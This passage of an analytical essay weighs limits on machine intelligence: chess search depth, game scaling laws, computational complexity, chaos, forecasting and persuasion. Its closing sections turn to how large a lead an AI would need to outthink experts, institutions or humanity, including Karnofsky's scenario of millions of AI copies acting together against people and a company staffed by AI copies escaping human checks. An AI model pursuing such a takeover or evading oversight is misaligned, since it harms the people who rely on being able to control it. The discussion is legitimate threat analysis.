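No human comes close to these programs. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3547 in 2021, 665 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player on record. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about two points in a hundred games against it. Stockfish's developers consider the gap almost impossible to measure, because a person would first have to get a few draws and wins against the program. Programs don't need special hardware to outplay people. In 2009, Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone, scored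 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Argentina. The phone's computing per joule was many millions of times below the conventional ceiling.

### Looking further ahead

The arithmetic of search helps explain why playing strength rises so slowly with computing. If a player has *b* options at each move, looking *d* moves ahead means considering *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences. With *k* times more computing, the player can look *x* moves further, where *b*<sup>*x*</sup> = *k*, so:

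*x* = log *k* / log *b*

A "move" here is one turn by one player.

| Options per move | Where the number comes from | Extra moves from 10 times more computing | Extra moves from a million times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Every point on an empty Go board | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 35 | Legal moves in a typical chess position | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 | Chess, skipping moves that can't affect the result | 1.3 | 7.7 |
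| 2 | A yes-or-no choice at each step | 3.3 | 20 |
| 1.5 | Stockfish 15.1 in a deep search | 5.7 | 34 |

Programmers can reduce *b*. Once a chess program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. Regan calculates that this alone cuts the effective number of options from between 30 and 40 to about 6. Searching unpromising moves less deeply cuts it to below 2. But with such shortcuts, Stockfish discards more than 90 per cent of the possible moves and sometimes misses a short forced win, so its 34 extra moves are not 34 moves of complete lookahead.

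For problems that require the kind of search in the table, the last stretch before the physical ceiling makes little difference. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to the ceiling itself would let a machine search less than one move further with 35 options per move, and about three moves further with two. The AI chip described earlier is about eight million times below the conventional ceiling at 8-bit precision. Closing that gap would add 4.5 moves with 35 options and 23 with two.

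A few extra moves of lookahead can decide a chess game. Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play against itself at different search depths, and found that each extra move of lookahead was worth about 200 rating points. At that rate, four extra moves would give an expected score of 0.99 out of 1 per game. A follow-up experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven moves, so four extra moves are worth less to a program that already searches deeply. But against a weak opponent, a player doesn't need a lead much larger than four moves.

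### A game that machines can master completely

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Nobody knows how far away perfect play is in chess, but Jones could measure this in Hex because an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning a game purely by self-play.

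A network with very little training played no better than random. After that, each tenfold increase in computing added about 500 Elo points, until the network played perfectly and stopped improving. On the largest board, reaching perfect play took just under three hours on a single graphics card. Jones saw no sudden jumps in performance that might suggest a network had discovered some key insight.

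In the rising part of the curve, a network with twice its opponent's computing won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computing, and the highest number wins. A player with *k* times as many draws as its opponent has *k*-to-one odds of winning, so each tenfold advantage in computing adds 400 Elo points. Perhaps each network has a pool of strategies and the larger pool more often contains the best one, but Jones regards the agreement as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

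*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago and points out that they can also be described in terms of odds. Elo points are logarithms of odds, so if rating rises with the logarithm of computing, the odds of winning rise as a power of computing. In chess, at 242 points per factor of ten, a thousand times more computing would give one side odds of about 65 to one, making it almost certain to win.

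Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the training computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that trend continued, a million times more computing would extend perfect play only from 9×9 to 16×16. The gap between random and perfect play also grew by about 500 points with each increase in size, so on a large board one player can be far stronger than another even when both are far from perfect.

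### Outside games

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in three practical fields, though on weaker evidence. In American weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in computing went with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of temperature forecasts three days ahead. That error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. In predicting how proteins fold, the gain was 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, but they could find figures for only five systems.

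In BP's search for offshore oil, the success rate of exploratory wells rose by 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power, after allowing for fields getting harder to find each year. This estimate excludes three other oil companies, two because they had too few data points and one because its record looked implausible. A success rate can't rise by 43 points more than twice, so the trend has to flatten soon unless harder fields keep lowering the rate.

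### Letting language models think longer

A language model can use extra computing after training by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Developers measure this reasoning in tokens, and several let users turn the amount up or down.

Turning up the effort setting usually improves performance. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent. The model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens, so each doubling of tokens added about seven percentage points. That rate can't continue for four more doublings, because the score would pass 100 per cent.

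More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two smaller models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens. One, a version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 28 per cent at 500 tokens. The gain from each additional 500 tokens tended to shrink, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens, then fell. Both models date from 2025, so today's best models may peak at a different point or not at all.

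*GIM* (2026) tested several kinds of reasoning and also found diminishing returns in a leading model. It measures ability in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and one logit equals about 174 Elo points. Across the models tested, moving from low to medium effort gained 0.42 logits (73 Elo points) on spatial and intuitive problems, but only 0.17 logits (30 points) on problems about satisfying constraints. The highest setting of GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits (two points) over the one below, which is within the margin of error.

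The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a small model can beat a larger one on hard problems if it uses its thinking time well. It also notes that gains are not guaranteed and depend on how the system searches for and checks answers. Generating many candidate answers helps little if the model can't recognise a correct one.

The returns look much better when measured by how long questions take people. *Think Fast* (2026) compared these times with the number of reasoning tokens a model needs. Questions that take people ten times as long need about 15 times as many tokens, so ten times the tokens correspond to questions that take people about seven times as long, which is close to proportional. This relationship describes what questions require and doesn't guarantee that a model will use extra tokens well. Still, it suggests that benchmark results flatten partly because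 scores stop at 100 per cent, while the length of a task has no such limit.

### The argument from computational complexity

Some writers think that hard problems keep any intelligence, human or artificial, within narrow limits. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, uses chemistry as his main example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still find molecules hard to model. Even the fastest and least accurate methods he knows of need four times as much computing for a molecule twice the size.

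Naam suggests that designing minds may be similar. If the work grew with the square of the intelligence of the result, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 30 per cent less intelligent than the AI that designed it. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues that because some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, people who work on such problems need not fear running out of work, at least for now.

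Both draw on *computational complexity theory*, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. The best-known hard problems are *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem exactly without the work growing explosively as the cases get bigger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

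In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen breaks the argument into steps and thinks that almost all of them fail. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are hard in this sense, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. This would bring it only slightly larger rewards, which would have only small effects in the long run.

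The first link fails because the theorems are about exact answers in the worst case. Programmers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million places worldwide that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise argues that even if no method works on every case, a particular case may have some regularity that a solver can exploit. In chess, finding the best move on ever-larger boards provably takes exponential time if the rules set no limit on the length of a game. But people play on an 8×8 board, where a phone can beat them using shortcuts that sometimes go wrong.

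Another reply is to change the problem. A warehouse robot may see worse than a person, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor to show it where it is. An intelligence agency that can't break a cipher can steal the key or tamper with the target's computer before it is delivered.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two machines may face the same growth in difficulty even though one is a million times faster or has a million times more hardware. How much this advantage helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, the faster machine can handle problems a thousand times as large. If each extra element doubles the work, it can handle only about 20 more elements, so the complexity argument remains fairly strong for such problems.

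Even then, a small lead may be enough to win. Gwern gives the example of the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating was 476 points above Carlsen's peak. Its expected score was 0.94 per game, but Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. He treats every game as a win or a loss, so draws would change the result somewhat. A small lead matters more in the same way wherever many small contests add up to a large one.

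Gwern replies to Naam's 70 per cent figure that an AI could always copy itself and get a successor exactly as intelligent as itself. Naam's model may show that improvement gets harder, but not that a machine would be stuck near the human level. Human brains already face diminishing returns. They have 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, which doesn't make people 113 times better at every task, but the difference was enough for people to take over the planet.

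Cryptography is the clearest case in which difficulty does set a practical limit. Its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case, and a nearly correct key is useless, so the replies about easy cases and approximate answers don't apply. *10 quick takes about AGI* says that some ciphers would probably withstand even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't protect anyone, because an attacker could bypass them.

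### Designing molecules and materials

Chemistry is a better test of these replies than chess, because it has no opponent whose mistakes a program can exploit. A molecule's behaviour depends on its electrons, which all influence one another, and the methods for calculating it vary enormously in how much computing they need.

| How the work grows with size *N* | Example | What a million times more computing adds |
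|---|---|---|
| *N*<sup>2</sup> | The fastest chemistry methods that Naam mentions | 1,000 times the size |
| *N*<sup>3</sup> | Density functional theory, the standard method in materials science | 100 times the size |
| *N*<sup>7</sup> | CCSD(T), a more accurate method for small molecules | 7 times the size |
| 2<sup>*N*</sup> | An exact simulation of *N* interacting particles with two states each | 20 more particles |

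Exact simulation is therefore hopeless for most large systems on ordinary computers, however efficient they become. But approximation has worked very well for proteins, one of Naam's own examples. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a medium-sized one has 10<sup>300</sup> possible configurations. Even at the physical ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need about 10<sup>249</sup> seconds to check them all. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures, so it can accurately predict the shapes of most proteins on ordinary AI chips without checking the configurations one by one.

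Approximation works less reliably when a small error in energy matters. A route 0.05 per cent longer than the best is fine for a delivery company. The same relative error in the total energy of a water molecule would be about 100 kilojoules per mole, several times the strength of a hydrogen bond between water molecules. At room temperature, an error of 6 kilojoules per mole in a reaction's energy barrier makes its predicted speed wrong by a factor of ten. Chemists still get useful answers, mainly because they compare similar molecules and most of the error cancels out. The error cancels poorly in materials whose electrons interact strongly, such as high-temperature superconductors, and methods that use little computing often fail there.

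Choosing easier cases helps a designer more than an analyst. A company looking for a better battery material can restrict its search to compounds it can model accurately with little computing, but a doctor who needs to know what a particular drug will do in a particular patient can't choose an easier drug or patient.

Chemists can also make a substance and measure it instead of calculating its properties. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one participant worries that any intelligence must eventually resort to trial and error, as evolution does. The post's writer replies that machine learning already greatly reduces the number of experiments in drug and materials research, and that people designed engines and processors without trying every arrangement of parts. The remaining experiments still take time, and faster computing doesn't speed up chemical reactions. Gwern suggests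 a quantum computer as an alternative, since it could imitate interacting electrons directly and avoid the exponential amount of computation needed to simulate their motion. Some questions about electrons would still be hard, and someone would first have to build a quantum computer that is large and reliable enough.

The value of a small lead depends on the goal. If two companies are racing to patent the same molecule, the one that searches slightly better may take the whole market. But if they want a room-temperature superconductor, and none exists among the candidates either can explore, searching better gains them nothing.

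## Tasks where the limit is information, not computing

A chess player can see the whole board, and a mathematician can prove a theorem without learning anything new about the world. On tasks like these, extra thinking can keep improving the results for a long time. Many other tasks depend on facts that nobody has. For example, a perfect reasoner would be no better than a child at predicting the next toss of a fair coin.

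If most important tasks resemble the coin toss, and people already do them about as well as the available information allows, a machine at the physical limits of computing would have little advantage over a person. The task ceiling *C* would be close to the human level *H* because information, not hardware, would limit performance.

### Who thinks people are near the ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, put this view in general terms in March 2026, in posts quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in an essay that Asia Times republished in July. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a quantity like height that could grow forever. Intelligence in this sense is how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, and no mind can get more out of its experience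 than the experience contains. Chollet compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, further polishing changes little. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound.

Nobody has measured how close people are to the best possible mind. Chollet's earlier paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), calls for a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between machines and people, but comparing people with an ideal mind is harder. One candidate for that ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that no computer can run. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

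People learn efficiently. They need far fewer words than a language model to learn a language, and *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell's reply to Chollet, notes that they score about 85 per cent on ARC, Chollet's test of inferring a new rule from a few examples. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model used a great deal of computing to score 87.5 per cent on the first version of the test. But such models train on much more data than a person ever sees, so their scores don't show that they learn more efficiently. Even if people are more efficient learners than machines, both might be far from the bound.

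Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real-world tasks where human limitations allow AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. They think many other tasks have a high *irreducible error* and that people are already close to that limit. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no reasoning can remove, because the outcome depends partly on chance or on unmeasured factors. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* attribute the human limit to computation in chess, missing knowledge in medical research, and the task itself in writing.

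The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools, or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical forum post from 2026, quotes both predictions in full.

According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Irreducible error can't support a thesis that strong, because a machine could be far better than people at chess, mathematics and molecular design and still be no better at predicting elections.

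Smith had suggested something similar a year before Chollet's posts: that people may have nearly reached the theoretical maximum in a few specialities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and exercising judgement. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but sounds like any other bright person when deciding where to have lunch. Smith treats this as a conjecture, and much of his essay is about how AI could transform the economy even if the conjecture is true.

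### Missing data

Suppose a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters puts a candidate at 51 per cent in a two-way race. The sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so on this evidence alone the candidate has roughly a 74 per cent chance of being ahead. A better statistician with a bigger computer would get the same 74 per cent from the same 1,000 answers. The pollster would need about 9,600 answers, still with 51 per cent support, to be 97.5 per cent sure that the candidate is ahead.

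Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2(*q* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *q* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores 2. If the available information supports a probability of *p*, the expected score is:

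2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error added by the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with *p* = 0.7, the first term is 0.42. A forecast of 60 per cent adds 0.02, and a forecast of 69 per cent adds only 0.0002. This is a numerical example of Chollet's ball. Halving a mistake removes three quarters of the error it adds, so a forecaster already within a few percentage points of the right probability has almost nothing left to gain.

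However, *p* is the right probability only for someone with a particular set of facts. Suppose an election looks like an even contest, and a good poll would move the chance of victory to either 90 or 10 per cent. The poll would cut the irreducible error from 0.50 to 0.18. "Irreducible" therefore means that more thought about the same data won't lower the error, though collecting more data can.

### Chaos

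Chaotic systems are harder to deal with, because even much better data extends a forecast only slightly. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is *δ*<sub>0</sub>, the error after time *t* is about *δ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*λt*</sup>, where *λ* is the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until this error reaches the largest one the user can tolerate, *Δ*. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

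*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*<sub>0</sub>)

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so making that error a thousand times smaller extends the horizon by (1/*λ*) ln 1,000, or about 6.9/*λ*, however accurate the measurement was before.

In a simplified weather forecast where errors double every two days, *λ* is about 0.35 per day. If the thermometers are off by half a degree and the user can tolerate an error of four degrees, the error can double three times, which gives a horizon of six days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more.

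Small errors matter more in pinball. When a ball hits a round bumper slightly to one side of the expected point, it leaves at a different angle, and its distance from the predicted path grows until the next bounce. If the bumpers are ten centimetres apart and the radii of ball and bumper add up to five centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by about five. The figures in the table are for a player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and wants to predict it to within a centimetre.

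| Precision of the starting measurement | Weather horizon | Pinball horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 days | 3 bounces |
| 1,000 times better | 26 days | 7 bounces |
| 1,000,000 times better | 46 days | 11 bounces |

In the last row, the pinball player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom. Quantum mechanics allows somewhat more precision, but only up to a limit. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle prevents any forecast beyond about 21 bounces, or two seconds of play, even with Lloyd's ultimate laptop.

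Better data also requires many more sensors. If sensors make independent errors, averaging a million of them is only a thousand times as precise as using one, so forecasting those extra 20 days of weather would take a million times as many sensors. Sotala's review for the journal *Physica Scripta*, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites the same rule for many kinds of prediction, in which predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. An earlier draft of the review (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares a limit on intelligence to the impossibility of machining a part with infinite precision. He argues that beyond some point in the future, more computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates.

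Heninger and Johnson, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, treat chaos as a reason why a superintelligence would not be omniscient. They are right that it limits any reasoner, since *λ* is a property of the weather or the pinball table and not of the forecaster. But machines could still forecast better than people. In the weather example, the better-equipped forecaster sees 26 days ahead and the other only six, which would be an enormous advantage for a farmer or a general. The advantage would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where errors on the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors on the scale of a storm system, so most of the benefit of very fine measurements would disappear within hours.

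Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. We can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next July. A reasoner who can act repeatedly also needs much less foresight than one who has to predict everything in advance. Pinball players can't predict the ball's path 20 bounces ahead, but they can watch the ball and move the flippers. A machine that reacted faster would play better without predicting any further ahead.

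### How far ahead people can see in politics

Some evidence suggests that political forecasts fail after a few years, though nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 15 years studying experts' long-term political and economic forecasts and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who usually disagreed about the value of expert intuition, jointly concluded that such long-term forecasting was impossible. They argued that the twentieth century would surely have been different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can know how.

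Over shorter periods, people can forecast much better than most experts do. Sotala draws on Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock named superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25, and the other participants had 0.37. A year later, the superforecasters' score was 0.07. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets 0.37 by being about 76 per cent sure of each answer, 0.25 by being 85 per cent sure, and 0.07 by being 96 per cent sure. The questions changed from year to year, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the other participants' first-year score of 0.37 was far above the irreducible error.

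Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. If errors in political forecasts grew as they do in a chaotic system, doubling every 20 days, forecasting 200 days further would require initial information about a thousand times more accurate. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, and they had no secret sources, so they could not have had a thousandfold advantage in data. Either errors in political forecasts grow slowly over such periods, or the other participants used their information poorly. Sotala infers that better forecasts don't always need exponentially more variables.

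He expects a machine to gain from considering more causes at once. Klein found that people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is small. One superforecaster weighed several influences on Saudi oil policy and summed them up as feeling "no-ish, 80%". A machine could make such a model explicit, include many more factors, and correct it after each mistake. It could also pursue several lines of research in parallel. Human teams already get some of this benefit. In the tournament's first year, they beat comparably trained individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points, although members had to read much of the same material separately.

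Poor human performance is an unreliable guide to how well a task can be done, because people also do badly when they get no feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau that classes weather forecasters and chess masters as good at their jobs, but not stockbrokers, parole officers or intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but an analyst may never find out. A newspaper reported that superforecasters did about 30 per cent better than analysts who could read classified material. Tetlock believes the report, but the agencies have not confirmed it. If it is correct, the analysts did much worse than was possible on their own subject, despite having more data than the superforecasters.

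Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. In the 2016 draft, Sotala also claimed that the limits hardly constrain AI in practice. The abstract of the accepted version drops that claim, which is sensible. Superforecasters predict better than ordinary experts, but their results don't show how much further prediction could improve.

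### AI against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction is about that remaining room. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the prediction is baseless and close to failing. It cites Forecasting Research Institute findings that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public and are about 20 per cent behind superforecasters. That gap is about a year of progress at recent rates, and the institute's straight-line projection shows models matching superforecasters by mid-2027.

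Narayanan and Kapoor rule out only a meaningful lead over trained people, so models overtaking the public doesn't count against their prediction, and neither would models matching superforecasters. If people are near the ceiling, the models should catch up and then stop improving, but a straight-line projection can't be used to tell whether they will. If several independent developers' models all levelled off near the superforecasters' scores in the years after parity, that would be good evidence for irreducible error. If the models kept improving on the same kinds of questions, the prediction would be wrong.

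For the first time, an AI has also won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament run by a forecasting website. The win shows that a machine can compete with the best human entrants, but one season is too little evidence to judge the size of any lead. Suppose two forecasters answer 50 questions, and the right probability for each question is 70 per cent. One forecaster always says 70 and the other always says 60. The one who says 60 will get the better total Brier score if 32 or fewer of the 50 events happen, and the chance of that is about 22 per cent. The one who says 70 would need about 320 questions to have a 97.5 per cent chance of finishing ahead. In a large field, the winner of any one season was probably lucky as well as skilled.

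A tournament that ranks entrants individually also doesn't test a machine against a team, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was strongest for teams with their own tools. The win narrows their claim but doesn't refute it. It is no longer plausible that forecasting depends on judgement that machines lack, but there could still be a limit, just above the best human scores, that neither people nor machines can exceed.

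### Persuasion

A persuader may lack information about the listener, but persuasion is also limited by the listener's ability to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor stress persuading people "against their own self-interest" because they think earlier tests overlooked that condition. In one such study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests reveal much about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

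*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites another test of persuasion, a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it could personalise its arguments. Personalising means using data about the listener, so part of GPT-4's advantage may have come from better information.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns trained people, so an AI would have to beat professional persuaders to cast doubt on it. A large win would refute the broader idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion. It would not refute the narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their self-interest, if the listeners only had to donate to a good cause, because Narayanan and Kapoor set that example aside. Donating does cost the donor money, however, and the prediction would be untestable if anything a person can be talked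 into counted as consistent with their self-interest.

The forum post also points to several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old. These deaths are grave evidence that such conversations can harm people. They can't show whether the prediction is right, because nobody knows how much the chatbot contributed in each case, and there was no trained human persuader for comparison. As their own evidence from outside the laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay from September 2025, that the AI manipulation of elections many people predicted has not materialised. That may be as much because voters are hard to reach as because they are hard to persuade.

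### From one task to another

Even if people are near the ceiling on elections and lunch, they may be far below it on other tasks. Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not like height, but thinks evolution brought people close to the optimum only where our ancestors needed it. He relies partly on the *no free lunch theorem*, which shows that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that is better on some must be worse on others. The theorem gives him little support, because most of those possible problems have no pattern. A mind could be near the optimum on every problem that arises in the real world without contradicting the theorem.

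Towell's argument from working memory is better. Chollet concedes that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook only stores things. Someone who writes down 500 variables can still only think about how a handful relate at a time, so they miss any pattern that shows up only when many are considered together.

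*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the example of proteins, whose shapes depend on how a great many parts interact at once. Human methods of predicting those shapes levelled off at an accuracy of about 40 per cent, and AlphaFold reached about 90. The 50-point gap was a failure to use the available information rather than irreducible error, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. The post concludes that people, with their lesser understanding, can't tell how random the world is. That is a fair warning against inferring a limit on prediction from human failure. By the same reasoning, though, success with proteins doesn't show that elections contain hidden patterns.

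Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool that people use. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. The forum post objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI also makes its users more capable. The comparison doesn't cover an AI that works alone or against its users. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that in chess, a human working with an AI can do little better than defer to it.

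Smith suspects that there may be many more cases like proteins. He uses "cloud laws" to mean regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine could learn and use. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the rules. If economies or turbulent plasmas have such laws, people could be performing far below what is possible on tasks that now look random. Language is a weak precedent, though, because people could already speak without being able to explain how, whereas with economies and plasmas they lack the skill as well as the explanation.

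An AI can also raise the limit set by available information by collecting new data. Smith gives the example of rare-earth refining, where Chinese companies lead because their workers have developed countless small tricks over four decades, many of them unwritten. A competitor could equip its employees with recording glasses and gloves, put sensors throughout its plant, and have an AI search the data for ways to improve the process. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, objects that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. That is true of a reasoner that only thinks, but the refinery's AI would produce new facts by proposing small experiments. Each experiment would still take as long as the chemical reactions involved.

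## How large an advantage is needed to outthink people

Under claim (b), an AI only has to be significantly closer to the physical limits of computing than people are. How much closer depends on which people it has to outthink. An AI could outthink any single mathematician but not a university, or outthink a university but not eight billion people with AI systems of their own.

### Four opponents

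| Opponent | Example | People | Computing that matches their brains (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | A mathematician | 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s |
| A team | A research group | 10 | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s |
| An institution | The Manhattan Project | 100,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s |
| Humanity with its tools | Everyone alive, and their computers | 8 billion | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, plus the computers |

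The last column adds up brains, which makes sense for work that people can divide among themselves. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that the project didn't become quick when John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, joined it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann couldn't have replaced the project either, because that would have taken the output of about 100,000 people.

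Other problems can't be divided among people, and a group does little better on them than its best member. Grace imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve grade 9 but nobody can solve grade 10. Working together doesn't let them solve grade 10 either, so an AI that can solve it outdoes all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 10 people will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100,000 about 4.4, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. The lead an AI needs therefore still grows with the size of the group, but far more slowly than the group itself.

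Outthinking an opponent doesn't always mean overpowering it. Grace notes that companies already do things far beyond any individual's ability and pursue their own goals, yet people mostly keep them under control. But companies are made up of people, who can refuse an order or report what they see. A company staffed by copies of an AI might not have that safeguard.

### Experts and teams in 2026

AI has already caught up with human experts in parts of mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch AI later corrected the set, which now has 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set, then solved the last problem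 that no AI had solved.

Few mathematicians, if any, could match that score working alone, because the problems come from many specialities. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so even a machine with a perfect score would only match them as a group.

Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If a proof of an open problem is correct, the model has done something no mathematician had managed, as in Grace's grade 10. But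 some problems are open only because few people have tried them, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how large the model's lead over mathematicians is.

AI has done worse at research that has no clear test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the outcome suggests that the agents were better at carrying out research than at producing findings that experts would accept.

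AI companies run such systems on chips like the Blackwell Ultra, which at 4-bit precision falls short of even the stricter estimate of the conventional ceiling by a factor of about 90,000. Claim (a) is therefore false for the mathematics that AI can already do at or above the level of experts. These results don't show that AI is superior in general, because an expert's job includes much that FrontierMath doesn't test, and the two research projects failed.

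### Winning by numbers

An AI no better than an expert might still beat an institution if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and asks who would win if, for whatever reason, they acted together against people.

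His numbers come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing such an AI would need. He assumes that training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Whoever trained the AI could then use the same computing to run it for:

10<sup>30</sup> FLOP ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies.

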